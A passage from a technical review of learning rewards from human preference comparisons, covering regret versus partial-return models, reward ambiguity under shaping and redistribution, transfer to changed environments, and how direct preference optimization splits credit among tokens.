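Regret predicted the control group's answers better than partial return in all four experiments, which supports the earlier study. This better fit also left less room for improvement. Displaying the quantity and training on the same game produced significant shifts towards both models. The other two interventions produced significant shifts only towards partial return.

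People found partial return easier to apply than regret but agreed with it less. In the first training experiment, those who learned to judge by regret rated their agreement with the rule at 6.3 out of 7 on average, while those who learned partial return rated theirs at 4.2. In the spaceship game, the regret group found it harder to concentrate and rated their ability to work out regret at 4.6, while the partial return group rated their ability to work out partial return at 6.0. The researchers suspect that learning two games and then calculating regret was too tiring, and suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead.

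The effect sizes warrant caution. The trained groups also saw a question that named the quantity they had learned, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of training from that of wording. The researchers excluded 9 of 19 people from both the control and partial return groups of the first training experiment, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so those who remained may have differed between groups. The significance tests treated answers as independent even though each person gave about 50, so the results probably look more certain than they are.

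One more experiment, with 10 people per group, added luck through tunnels that carry the van to a random other tunnel. In the control group, the error-free model that counts luck (change in expected return) predicted 67.8 percent of answers and regret predicted 65.9 percent, which is too close to say which one people follow. Asking about decision-making lowered regret's figure to 61.2 percent, though not significantly. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people count luck, but its only significant effect was to make their answers fit the Boltzmann version of the regret model better.

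### Which answers to ask for

An experimenter who can influence how people judge can choose what the data will identify. Answers based on partial return give more information about the reward itself, and people learn to give them quite easily. Answers based on regret are a safer choice if the aim is only to find the optimal policy.

In the first training experiment, the reward functions learned from people's answers often led to poor driving, even though training had made those answers fit the partial return model much better. The researchers had generated most segments with random moves, and only 72 of the 500 pairs contained a segment that ended early. When they added 50 more such pairs, answered by computer, the learned policies were near-optimal more often. Training people to judge by regret improved the policies of a learner that assumed regret, without any added pairs.

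The paper also suggests collecting both kinds of answer and labeling them by kind, so that the learner can get from each the information that the other lacks.

Oddly, in the same training experiment, a learner that assumed people judge by partial return did well with answers from people trained to judge by regret, but often failed with answers from people trained to judge by partial return. The researchers tentatively suggest that it did well because it had found the optimal advantage and used it as a reward.

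### Mistaking advantage for reward

The two models have the same mathematical form. Each assigns a number to every step, adds up the numbers within a segment, and puts the difference between two segments' sums into the Boltzmann formula. A program that fits these numbers to people's answers works the same way whether the numbers stand for rewards or advantages. If people judge by regret, the program will learn optimal advantages, even if its designers believe it is learning rewards.

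In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues show that this mistake does no harm when the advantages are exact, because a run's total reaches its maximum of 0 only if every action is optimal. In the grid world where each move gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2, so the shortest route still has the highest total.

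Using advantages as rewards can even speed up learning, because the agent is penalized for a mistake immediately instead of later. Knox and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated tasks with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning method. The agent learned faster from advantages than from the true reward, even when the advantages were estimated from comparisons.

Reward estimates can cause trouble, however, because comparisons of equally long segments don't show whether the estimates are all too high or too low by the same constant. When an agent adds up the estimates over a run, that constant is counted once per step, so it shifts the total more for longer runs.

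The constant matters when it is large enough to make the total around a loop positive. In an undiscounted task with fixed outcomes, the advantages around a loop add up to its true reward, because the agent returns to its starting state and the state values cancel. Stepping away from the goal and back has a total advantage of −2 + 0 = −2, which is also the total reward for the two moves. If every estimate is 0.5 too high, this loop totals −1 and the agent still heads for the goal. If every estimate is 1.5 too high, the loop totals +1, so the agent can keep increasing its total by going back and forth and never has to finish.

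Estimates that are too low can instead make the agent end a run it should continue. Suppose driving around has a reward of 0 and the only way to end the run is to hit a sheep, which has a reward of −50. The agent should drive around forever. But if every estimate is 0.1 too low, endless driving totals minus infinity and hitting the sheep totals only −50.1, so the agent heads for the sheep. A discount can prevent this. At γ = 0.99, endless driving would total −10, and the agent would stay away from the sheep.

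Knox and colleagues predicted the direction of the bias from the loop whose estimates have the highest total. An agent that treats the estimates as rewards will never end the run if that total is positive, and will always end it if the total is negative. When this bias conflicts with what the task requires, the agent should therefore do worse than one that just takes the action with the highest estimate. Otherwise, it should do at least as well.

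They tested the prediction on 90 small grid tasks, with 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons, segments of one or two steps, and simulated people who judged by regret with or without errors, for a total of 1,080 runs. The two ways of using the estimates performed the same in 1,005 runs. Of the other 75, 73 matched the prediction, and both agents were near-optimal in the remaining two.

So the mistake rarely mattered in these tasks, and when it did, the bias about ending the run accounted for nearly all the difference. But a designer can't easily use this to tell in advance whether a learned reward is safe, because nobody has worked out what makes the best loop positive or negative, and Knox and colleagues warn against relying on it.

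### Adding steps after the end

One way to remove the bias is to subtract the highest estimate in each state from all the estimates for that state, so that the best action always has a value of 0. When Knox and colleagues did this in 90 small grid tasks, the two ways of using the estimates performed identically. They still advise against it, because nobody can be sure that people judge by regret. If people judged by partial return, the estimates would be rewards, and subtracting a different amount in each state could change the optimal policy.

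It helps to include segments that run past the end of the task, whether people judge by partial return or by regret. If they judge by partial return, these segments fix the reward's additive constant. If they judge by regret, people treat a step after the end like an optimal step before it, so when the learner sets the value of steps after the end to 0, their answers move the value of the best action in each state towards 0 too.

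To measure the effect, Knox and colleagues generated three-step segments with random moves in 30 grid tasks. In one version they kept segments that reached the end early, and in the other they replaced them. Keeping them brought the highest estimate in each state significantly closer to 0 at every data set size, though not all the way. The agent that used the estimates as rewards did significantly better at every size except the smallest, 300 comparisons. The agent that just took the action with the highest estimate hardly benefited. (The caption of the relevant graph has the two agents the other way round, which conflicts with the paper's text and with its explanation of the effect.)

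In the published version of the paper, Knox and colleagues conclude that when runs can differ in length, the mistaken assumption works only if the data include such steps. Even then, they found that it performed somewhat worse than the correct interpretation, and the bias about ending the run didn't always disappear.

If people judge by regret, an agent can take the action with the highest estimated advantage, without first turning advantages into rewards and running reinforcement learning on them. *Contrastive Preference Learning* also starts from the regret model, but fits a policy directly to people's choices.

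### The opposite mistake

A learner can also assume that people judge by regret when they actually judge by partial return. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* illustrates this with two states, "good" and "bad". In each state the agent can stay or move to the other. Staying in the good state gives a reward of −ε, where ε is small and positive, and moving out of it gives 0. Either action in the bad state gives −1.

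With ε = 0.1, the agent should stay in the good state and lose 0.1 per step. If it moves, it avoids that loss now but loses 1 on the next step. People who judge one-step segments by partial return don't count the later loss, so at β = 1 they prefer moving to staying 52.5 percent of the time. A learner that assumes regret infers that staying is a mistake, so the agent always leaves the good state. People judge the two actions in the bad state equal, so the learner ranks them equally. If the agent picks between them at random, it spends two thirds of its time in the bad state and loses 0.67 per step on average.

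This calculation assumes that people compare only steps from the same state. In the paper's version, they compare steps from both states, and the paper's claim that the learner must still rate staying below moving doesn't hold when ε is small. People prefer either step from the good state to either step from the bad one more than 70 percent of the time, which pushes the learner to rate both good-state steps as highly as possible. Because an advantage can't exceed 0, the best fit for ε = 0.1 gives staying and moving an advantage of 0 each, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over the other. The learner still fails to find the right policy, but it doesn't favor the wrong one.

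A learner that assumed partial return would recover all four rewards up to a constant from the same answers. The constant doesn't change which behavior is best here because the task never ends. Planning ahead with these rewards would show that the agent should stay.

### Which learner works with which choices?

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* also compares the mismatches between partial return, regret and bootstrapped return, which is partial return plus the person's own estimate of the return after the segment. The table shows whether each learner is sure to find a reward that ranks behaviour as the person does, given unlimited data of the right kind. Where people judge by regret, the results also assume that the learner knows the true transition probabilities.

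| People judge by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs about the environment | yes | yes | yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can also fit choices based on partial return by setting the value of every final state to 0. With the same setting, it can fit choices based on regret by using advantages as rewards. If people's beliefs are correct, these advantages rank policies in the true environment the same way the original reward does.

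Advantages calculated from false beliefs can mislead all three learners. In the treasure example, the person who wrongly believes the grid wraps around gives a high advantage to going left at the left edge. A learner that assumes partial return or bootstrapped return will treat this advantage as a reward, so the agent will keep driving into the wall. A learner that assumes regret will also recommend going left there.

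When people judge by bootstrapped return, a learner that assumes partial return can infer different rewards depending on which pairs people compare. In the paper's example, action a gives a reward of 0 and action b gives 0.5 in the same state. Either action can lead to a state the person values at 1 or one they value at −1. If a leads to the better state and b to the worse one, a scores 1 and b scores −0.5, and at β = 1 people choose a 82 percent of the time. If the outcomes are swapped, they choose b 92 percent of the time. A learner that looks for a state-action reward and ignores the final states will therefore rate a above b if a leads to the better state in more than about 57 percent of the pairs. This can happen even if the person values both states correctly.

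The paper considers endless runs, where adding a constant to every reward leaves the ranking unchanged. This is why the table seems to contradict the finding that using advantages as rewards can bias an agent for or against ending a run. In a task that can end, even people with correct beliefs would have to compare segments that determine the constant before a learner could safely assume partial return.

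On this evidence, bootstrapped return looks like the safest assumption, because it works in every case where one of the other two does. But the table doesn't show how much data each learner needs. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return has to estimate an extra number for every state, and with short segments it may be unable to separate reward from value. Neither human study tested bootstrapped return. It is consistent with people's attention to more than partial return, and with a result the paper cites from Christiano and colleagues, in which the learned rewards often reflected reward that people expected later. Both observations also fit regret, and distinguishing regret from bootstrapped return would require people whose beliefs about the environment are known to be wrong.

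## When does the remaining ambiguity matter in a new environment?

Engineers often train a robot in a simulator and then use it in a building with slipperier floors. People still want the same things from the robot, but the dynamics (the probabilities with which actions lead to next states) change. Two reward functions with the same optimal actions in the simulator may have different optimal actions in the building. Whether they do depends on which kind of ambiguity the comparisons left.

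### Potential shaping

If the discount stays the same, shaping a transition reward is harmless under any dynamics, because it changes a run's return by −Φ(s₀) however likely the run is. Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions agree on all lotteries over runs from the same state exactly when they differ by shaping and positive rescaling.

Requiring two reward functions to agree on all lotteries is slightly stricter than transfer needs, because no environment can produce some of those lotteries. In one example, the only rewarded action gives 1 if the agent stays where it is and 0.5 if it moves to a second state. Swapping the two numbers is neither shaping nor rescaling. But the action still has a positive expected reward under any dynamics, and no other action is rewarded, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

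The potential must also be zero wherever runs end in the new environment. Suppose the fork now ends as soon as the agent reaches u. Going left then earns 0 under r, which rewards leaving u, but still earns 1 under r′, which rewards reaching u.

Changing the discount is more dangerous. Skalse and Abate consider an agent that can go from s₀ to s₂ directly or through s₁. Shaping can add γX to the reward for the first step of the detour and subtract X from the reward for the second, which leaves the detour's return unchanged at the original discount γ. If people's answers reflect a discount of 0.99 but the agent uses 0.98, the same shaping changes the detour's return by 0.99X − 0.98X = 0.01X. An X of 1,000 raises the return by 10, and an X of −1,000 lowers it by 10. Skalse and Abate proved that after any change of discount, data that can't reveal shaping will fit two reward functions that rank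 policies in nearly opposite orders, unless the agent's actions don't affect where it goes.

### Transitions and endings that used to be impossible

Suppose the fork is changed so that L leads to v and R leads to u. Under r, the agent should now choose R. But comparisons of whole runs in the old fork also fit r′, which a learner with a state-action reward would represent as a reward of 1 for choosing L in s. An agent maximizing that reward would keep choosing L.

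A transition reward doesn't solve this problem. It could give 1 for reaching u by action L, but nobody has seen the agent reach u by action R, so the reward for that step could be anything. Skalse and colleagues note that if the two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward in the new environment depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias, meaning how it fills in what the data leave open.

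A reward function with a narrower domain has fewer values left undetermined in a new environment. If a draw becomes possible in the gamble, the earlier comparisons don't determine a transition reward for it. A state-action reward assigns the same value to every outcome of "risk", including a draw, which is correct only if people don't care about the outcome.

Comparisons of equal-length segments leave the reward function undetermined up to a constant shift. The shift is harmless if the task never ends, but if the new environment has an exit, an agent whose learned rewards are uniformly too high may stay when it should leave, as in the grid world with a goal.

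Segments that run past the end of an episode would determine the constant, but an environment that never ends has no such segments. An experimenter who expects the agent to have a choice about stopping therefore needs to include an exit in the training environment.

### How redistribution can make the reward arbitrary

People who judge by regret can't distinguish rewards that differ by next-state redistribution. This ambiguity is harmless in the original environment, but Skalse and colleagues proved that it can be as bad as possible in a new one.

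Let R₁ be the true reward, and choose any number L(s,a) for each state and action. Their theorem says that some reward R₂ has two properties:

- R₂ differs from R₁ only by next-state redistribution under the old dynamics.
- Under the new dynamics, the expected reward of R₂ is exactly L(s,a) for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed.

To prove this, take one such state and action. Let p₁, …, pₙ be the old probabilities of the possible next states, q₁, …, qₙ the new ones, and x₁, …, xₙ the rewards that R₂ should assign. They have to satisfy two linear equations:

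p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ = p₁R₁(s,a,s₁) + … + pₙR₁(s,a,sₙ)

q₁x₁ + … + qₙxₙ = L(s,a).

Two such equations always have a solution unless one list of coefficients is a multiple of the other. Since the p's and the q's both add up to 1, that multiple would have to be 1, which would mean the probabilities hadn't changed. Each state and action has its own rewards x₁, …, xₙ, so the learner's data are consistent with all these solutions holding at once.

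In the gamble, let w be the reward for a win and l the reward for a loss. Playing safe is always worth 0. At even odds, taking the risk is worth 0.5, so 0.5w + 0.5l = 0.5. If the chance of winning falls to 0.25, taking the risk is worth L = 0.25w + 0.75l. Solving the two equations gives w = 1.5 − 2L and l = 2L − 0.5. The table shows what taking the risk is worth under three solutions.

| Rewards for a win and a loss | Chance of winning 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
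|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and −10 | 0.5 | 0.29 | −4.75 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| −198.5 and 199.5 | 0.5 | 4.48 | 100 |

If the true rewards are 11 and −10 and the learner has settled on 1 and 0, its agent keeps gambling at the new odds and loses an average of 4.75 per gamble. An agent that uses the old advantages as rewards (0 for risk, −0.5 for safe) also keeps gambling.

The table also shows that a small change in the odds causes a large error only if the learned rewards are large. If the chance of winning is q, risk is worth 0.5 + (q − 0.5)(w − l), so the error grows with the gap between the two payoffs. Keeping the learned rewards small gives some protection, but the theorem does not limit their size.

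Skalse and Abate give a larger example on a grid that wraps around at the edges. In training, "right" moves the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other moves are slippery in the same way. One reward function could give 1 for each of the three rightward steps. Another could give −1 for a step straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal one, which also averages 1. If both functions reverse these signs for leftward steps, they agree on the expected reward of every move. Once the moves are no longer slippery, an agent maximizing the first reward function goes right, while one maximizing the second goes left.

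These problems don't arise if people judge by return and make Boltzmann errors, because their answers then show separately what a win and a loss are worth. They also don't arise if people judge by deterministic regret, which counts luck and leaves only shaping undetermined. So the kind of judgment that always identifies the best policy in the old environment transfers worst to a new one.

### Why a state-action reward isn't enough

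Skalse and colleagues point out that their theorem relies on rewards that depend on the next state. Redistribution alone can't change a state-action reward, but it can when combined with shaping, as in the delayed gamble.

In that task, playing safe is worth 0.3. When the agent has an even chance of reaching u, regret comparisons fit both the true reward, which gives 2 for leaving u, and another reward, which gives 0.5 for taking the risk. If the chance of reaching u falls to 0.1, then with the discount of 0.5, taking the risk is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1 under the true reward, so the agent should play safe. Under the other reward, taking the risk is still worth 0.5, so the agent takes it.

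The size of the error follows from the formula for this ambiguity. The learner may have found R(s,a) + γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s), with the expectation taken under the old dynamics. Removing the part that is ordinary shaping under the new dynamics leaves an error of

γ(E_old[Φ(S′)] − E_new[Φ(S′)]).

In the delayed gamble, Φ(u) is 2 and Φ(v) is 0, so the error is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4, which is the difference between 0.5 and 0.1. A state-action reward limits the errors somewhat. Because all actions share one potential, the errors can't take arbitrary values for each action separately, as they can with a transition reward.

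Even when the reward depends only on the state, the remaining ambiguity can affect which action is best in a new environment. In the task with "middle" and "spread", leaving u, m and v gives rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and people who judge by regret are indifferent between the two actions. Reversing the rewards to 0, 1 and 2 would produce the same ties. If the environment changes so that "spread" leads to u 90 percent of the time, its expected reward on the second step is 1.8 under the true rewards and 0.2 under the reversed ones, while "middle" gives 1 under both.

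### Combining kinds of answers

Data sources with different ambiguities can complement each other. For example, Q-values and the returns of whole runs together determine the reward of every reachable transition. A change to the reward that leaves both the same would have to be a shaping term that averages zero for every action, so its potential Φ would satisfy Φ(s) = γE[Φ(S′)] in every reachable state. Where |Φ| is largest, it would then be at most γ times itself, so Φ must be zero everywhere.

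People can't give exact Q-values, but they can make regret comparisons and compare whole runs by return. Adding return comparisons to regret comparisons removes the redistribution ambiguity, which matters most when the odds change. In the gamble, the learner can infer from regret comparisons that w + l = 1. If people also compare a win with playing safe by return, the learner finds w = 11 and therefore l = −10. If the learner already has return comparisons of whole runs, regret comparisons add no information about reachable transitions, because neither kind can detect the remaining shaping.

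### Collecting answers under several dynamics

An experimenter can also keep one kind of question and vary the environment. If people judge the gamble by regret at even odds and again when the chance of winning is 0.25, the learner has two equations:

0.5w + 0.5l = 0.5 and 0.25w + 0.75l = −4.75.

Their only solution is w = 11 and l = −10, so the learner can now predict what the gamble is worth at any odds. With three outcomes, it needs three suitably different sets of odds. Suppose the gamble can also end in a draw, with probability 0.2 in both training environments. The learned reward then transfers to any new odds that keep the probability of a draw at 0.2, but not to others.

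Most theory on this approach concerns demonstrations, which leave much the same ambiguity as regret comparisons. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that a learner free to choose any dynamics can recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible, with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a given set of environments to determine the reward up to a constant. It also gives conditions under which a reward that the data don't fully identify still transfers to a new environment.

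Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They generated random tasks with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 training environments, gave each learner 100 demonstrations, and computed the largest loss over 1,000 unseen environments. In one version, the reward transferred about equally badly between any two training environments. In the other, some environments were alike and some were very different. The table gives the average worst-case loss, multiplied by 100.

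| Source of the 100 demonstrations | Evenly diverse environments | Unevenly diverse environments |
|---|---|---|
| One environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| All ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| The most informative environment each time | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| One environment, copying behaviour without learning a reward | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With data from a single environment, copying the demonstrator's behaviour worked better than learning a reward. The learned reward's ambiguity outweighed its expected advantage of transferring to environments where copied behaviour doesn't.

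Villin and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the loss in a new environment. One part of the bound shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from aspects of the reward that no training environment reveals, so more demonstrations in the same environments don't reduce it. An environment can be useful for learning the reward even if the task is impossible there. In a maze experiment, their method often chose mazes with all the goals walled off, because an agent that wanders evenly there shows that no reachable square is better than another.

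### Transfer experiments with comparisons

In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) learned rewards from comparisons and tested them on new maps. Ten simulated users with different preferences compared routes across brick, gravel, sand and grass on a 15-by-15 grid. The method, CRED, samples several reward functions that fit the answers so far and finds a good route for each. It also alters the terrain to find the pair of routes whose comparison should be most informative.

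Training started from one map, and the researchers tested the learned rewards on three others. Agents using CRED's rewards fell short of the best possible return by 0.70 percent on average, compared with 4.43 to 6.32 percent for four other methods. The standard deviations were large, at 6.58 percentage points for CRED and more than 13 for the others.

Varying the environment wasn't enough by itself. A version that altered the terrain but based its routes on a single best guess of the reward fell short by 4.77 percent, and one that sampled several rewards on a fixed map fell short by 4.54 percent. On street networks, altering the environment without sampling several rewards increased the shortfall from 0.62 to 3.49 percent.

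In a follow-up reported in *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people answered six questions per task. The researchers told them what to prefer, such as keeping a robot arm away from electronics, so that the true reward was known. The table shows the median correlation between learned and true rewards.

| Questions | Tabletop task | Delivery route |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random behaviour in randomly varied environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
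| Behaviour based on the best guess, in one environment | 0.51 | 0.38 |

CRED's lead over random environments on the tabletop task wasn't statistically significant. The two other methods also differ in how they generate behaviour, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of varied environments. In simulation, random environments made little difference to the method based on the best guess.

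Both CRED papers assume that people judge by return and that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. These assumptions rule out redistribution in advance, so the improvements probably come from asking better questions when the number of questions is limited. In most of the tasks, the environments differed in terrain or the position of objects. Only a simulated moon landing with variable wind changed where actions lead, and the result reported for it was the correlation between the learned and true rewards (0.998), not how well an agent landed in new winds. No published experiment seems to have learned an unrestricted transition reward from comparisons and then changed the transition probabilities.

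## What do comparisons of language model answers identify?

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers often train these models on comparisons in which people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. With Boltzmann errors, these comparisons determine how much better one answer to a prompt is than another, but not how answers to different prompts compare or how an answer's reward is divided among its tokens.

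### Text as a decision process

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats the prompt and the tokens written so far as the state, and the next token as the action. The next state is the same text with that token added, and an end marker finishes the answer. Work on language models typically does not discount rewards within an answer.

Every action has a fixed outcome, so next-state redistribution cannot change the reward of any transition that can occur. The three domains of reward are also nearly equivalent, because the new text contains both the old text and the added token, so a reward that depends only on the text reached can express any transition reward. (If the agent collects a state's reward on leaving it, the task needs one extra step after the end marker.) Restricting the reward to states therefore removes none of the ambiguity here, although it removed most of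 it on the grid.

### One constant per prompt

If we treat the whole answer as a single action, the reward is a function r(x,y) of the prompt x and the answer y. Adding any number f(x) to the reward of every answer to x leaves people's choices unchanged, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. Each prompt is a start state, and the added constant can differ between prompts.

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues use this fact to train a model on comparisons without first learning a separate reward function. The model should earn a high expected reward but pays a penalty of λ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. The best policy is then

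π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = λ log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + λ log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels from the difference in reward. The learner can therefore adjust the policy until the log-ratios predict people's choices. The paper calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x), and proves that equivalent reward functions lead to the same choices and the same optimal policy.

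Rawat gives a small example in which the prompt is an engine's mileage and the answer is "keep" or "replace". Keeping the engine has a reward of 1 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, and replacing it has a reward of −0.5 at either. With λ = 0.5, the log-ratios give keeping a value of 0.24 at low mileage and 0.30 at high mileage. They preserve the gap between keeping and replacing, which is 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage, but they make keeping look slightly better at high mileage than at low.

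This does no harm if the model only has to answer the prompt it gets, but it would mislead a developer who used the scores to find the prompts the model handles worst.

### Conversations with several turns

The constants can cause problems in a conversation, because an answer influences the next prompt. Suppose a user reports that a program has crashed. Suggesting a restart has a reward of 1 and ends the conversation. Asking for the error message has a reward of 0 but leads to a second prompt with two possible answers, whose rewards are 3 and 1. With a discount of 0.9 between turns, asking has a total value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the model should ask.

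People who judge each answer by its own reward prefer the restart 73 percent of the time at β = 1. To find that asking is better, the learner must add the later reward, which it knows only up to a constant. According to Rafailov and colleagues, earlier work set the average reward for each prompt to zero. If all answers to a prompt are equally common, rewards of 1 and 0 become 0.5 and −0.5, and rewards of 3 and 1 become 1 and −1. Asking then seems to be worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4, which is less than the restart's 0.5.

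The developers of ChatGPT, Sparrow and similar systems didn't face this calculation because they ignored later turns. Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that these developers learned a reward from single answers and then trained the model to maximise each answer's reward by itself, which amounts to a discount of 0. They object that this contradicts how rewards normally work in a task with several steps, and that the developers didn't explain it. The data can't identify a better discount, because each answer is a one-step segment.

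They propose interpreting the learned function as an optimal advantage. People who judge by regret have already taken the later turns into account. In the example, the restart has an advantage of 1 − 2.7 = −1.7, so people prefer asking 85 percent of the time. A model that always gives the highest-scoring answer to the current prompt will then ask, without needing a discount or the missing constants, and the training program can stay the same.

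This interpretation is tidier, but it assumes that people can foresee how a conversation will go. The main evidence for regret comes from a driving game, and Knox and colleagues don't test the idea on conversations. If the task ends with the answer, return and regret predict the same choices, so comparisons of answers couldn't show which one people use. The discount matters again if the model adds up scores over several turns, unless the best answer to every prompt scores exactly 0. Subtracting each prompt's best score from the scores of all its answers would ensure this, but finding the best of all possible answers is hard.

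### Credit within an answer

If each token has its own reward, comparisons of complete answers can't reveal potential shaping, because a complete answer is a whole trajectory. Without a discount, shaping adds Φ(next text) − Φ(current text) to a token's reward, where Φ is 0 for finished answers and can take any value for unfinished texts.

Suppose people compare three two-token answers to the prompt "What is the capital of India?": "New Delhi", "New York" and "Old Delhi". Their choices show that "New Delhi" is worth 2 more than "New York" and 1 more than "Old Delhi". All three sets of token rewards below fit these choices.

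| | All credit on the last token | Optimal advantage | Another split |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New" | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| "Delhi" after "New" | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| "York" after "New" | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| "Old" | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| "Delhi" after "Old" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total for "New Delhi" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total for "New York" | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Total for "Old Delhi" | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The reward function in the last column rewards "York" and penalizes "New", but it predicts the same preferences as those in the other columns. There are five unknown rewards and two known differences, so three numbers remain free. These are the potentials of the prompt, "New" and "Old".

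In larger cases, comparisons can leave only a small share of the numbers free and still not determine how an answer's reward is divided among its tokens. If there are ten possible tokens and every answer has three, there are 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 token rewards. Comparisons determine 999 combinations of them and leave 111 numbers free, one for each unfinished text, counting the empty one. Those free numbers allow the reward of any single answer to be divided among its tokens in any way. If answers differ in length, however, comparisons reveal a constant added to every token's reward, which comparisons of equally long segments could not.

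A developer who only wants the best answers can put all the credit on the last token. How the credit is split among tokens matters when someone uses token rewards to find the mistake in an answer or to speed up training.

### How direct preference optimization splits the credit

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues show that direct preference optimization selects one particular split. For a token a that turns text s into s′, they derive

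λ log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s),

where V is the optimal value, including the penalty for departing from the reference model. The log-ratio is therefore the original token reward after shaping with Φ = V. They proved that log-ratios of this form can reproduce the preferences generated by any token reward, provided that both answers in a pair start from the same prompt and are complete.

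The added condition is that the probabilities of the next token must sum to 1. This gives one equation for each unfinished text, as many as there are free potentials. Rafailov and colleagues find the same freedom in the language model's raw scores for the next token. Adding one number to all of these scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, and that number acts as the potential.

With unlimited data the split is unique, but it depends on the reference model. In the example, let λ = 1 and suppose the reference model is equally likely to start with "New" or "Old", and equally likely to follow "New" with "Delhi" or "York". ("Delhi" always follows "Old".) The formula gives "New" a reward of 0.19, "Delhi" after it 0.57 and "York" after it −1.43. If the reference model instead follows "New" with "York" nine times out of ten, these rewards become −0.28, 1.51 and −0.49. The reward of "New" falls,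 even though people's preferences are the same, because steering the model away from "York" afterwards incurs a larger penalty.

*From r to Q* gives at best suggestive evidence that this split finds the right tokens. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then put errors into correct summaries. In one summary, they changed a job offer of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management position. The token rewards singled out the inserted errors. But this is one of a few examples, and the paper reports no error rate.

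Later work often assumes the same split. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) assumes that an answer's reward is a linear combination of token rewards, which alone is consistent with every column in the table. The split comes from the paper's use of direct preference optimization to estimate the token rewards.

Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) acknowledge in *Se-DPO* that token rewards are determined only up to shaping, and they adopt the log-ratio as a convention. Their method weights tokens during training by the size of the log-ratio and the reference model's uncertainty. These weights changed a lot during a test run. Only 33.6 percent of the tokens in the top fifth by weight early in the run were still there at the end, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance.

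With one version of the training data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method raised the win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 40.8 to 50.6 percent compared with ordinary direct preference optimization, but lowered the score on the MT-Bench benchmark from 8.2 to 6.9. Neither score measures whether the method put weight on the tokens that people cared about. Unequal weights also stop the shaping terms from cancelling, so the learner would have predicted different preferences under a different convention.

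### Rules and data that fix the split

A developer could instead decide that the end marker always earns 0, and have people judge answers that break off at any point. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the reward for stopping at s, so fixing that reward at 0 forces every potential to be zero. A token's reward is then the score of the answer cut off just after that token, minus the score of the answer cut off just before it. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) describes an existing method, RED, that uses these differences to split an answer's reward among its tokens.

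The result may not be what the developer wants. If people rated the one-word answer "New" 1 below "New York", "York" would get a reward of 1 and "Delhi" a reward of 3. "York" is the wrong word, but its reward would be positive because people would have rated a wrong city above an incomplete name. Also, a learner trained only on comparisons of complete answers has to extrapolate the scores of incomplete ones.

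*Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (2025) gives every partial answer a reward and assumes that people compare complete answers by the average of these rewards. The comparisons still don't determine how reward is split among partial answers, because raising the reward of one partial answer and lowering the rewards of all complete answers that begin with it by the same amount leaves every average unchanged. Comparisons also can't reveal a constant added to every reward, even when the answers differ in length, because it shifts every average equally. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) splits the reward using design rules that balance it across sentences and then concentrate it on the more important tokens within each sentence. These rules determine a split, but the comparisons provide no evidence for it.

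More informative data can come from tasks where a program checks the final answer. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe token credit learned from whole answers as "weakly identified". They train a model to predict, from every partial solution to a maths problem, whether the solution will be correct. Each partial solution has a definite success rate for a given model writing the continuations, so credit based on changes in that rate is not arbitrary. Their score is adjusted for length and trained with a margin, so it is only loosely a probability. The credit also depends on which model continues the text. If the correct answer starts with "New" but is not "New York", "New" would get a low value under a model that nearly always follows it with "York", even though it is the right first word.

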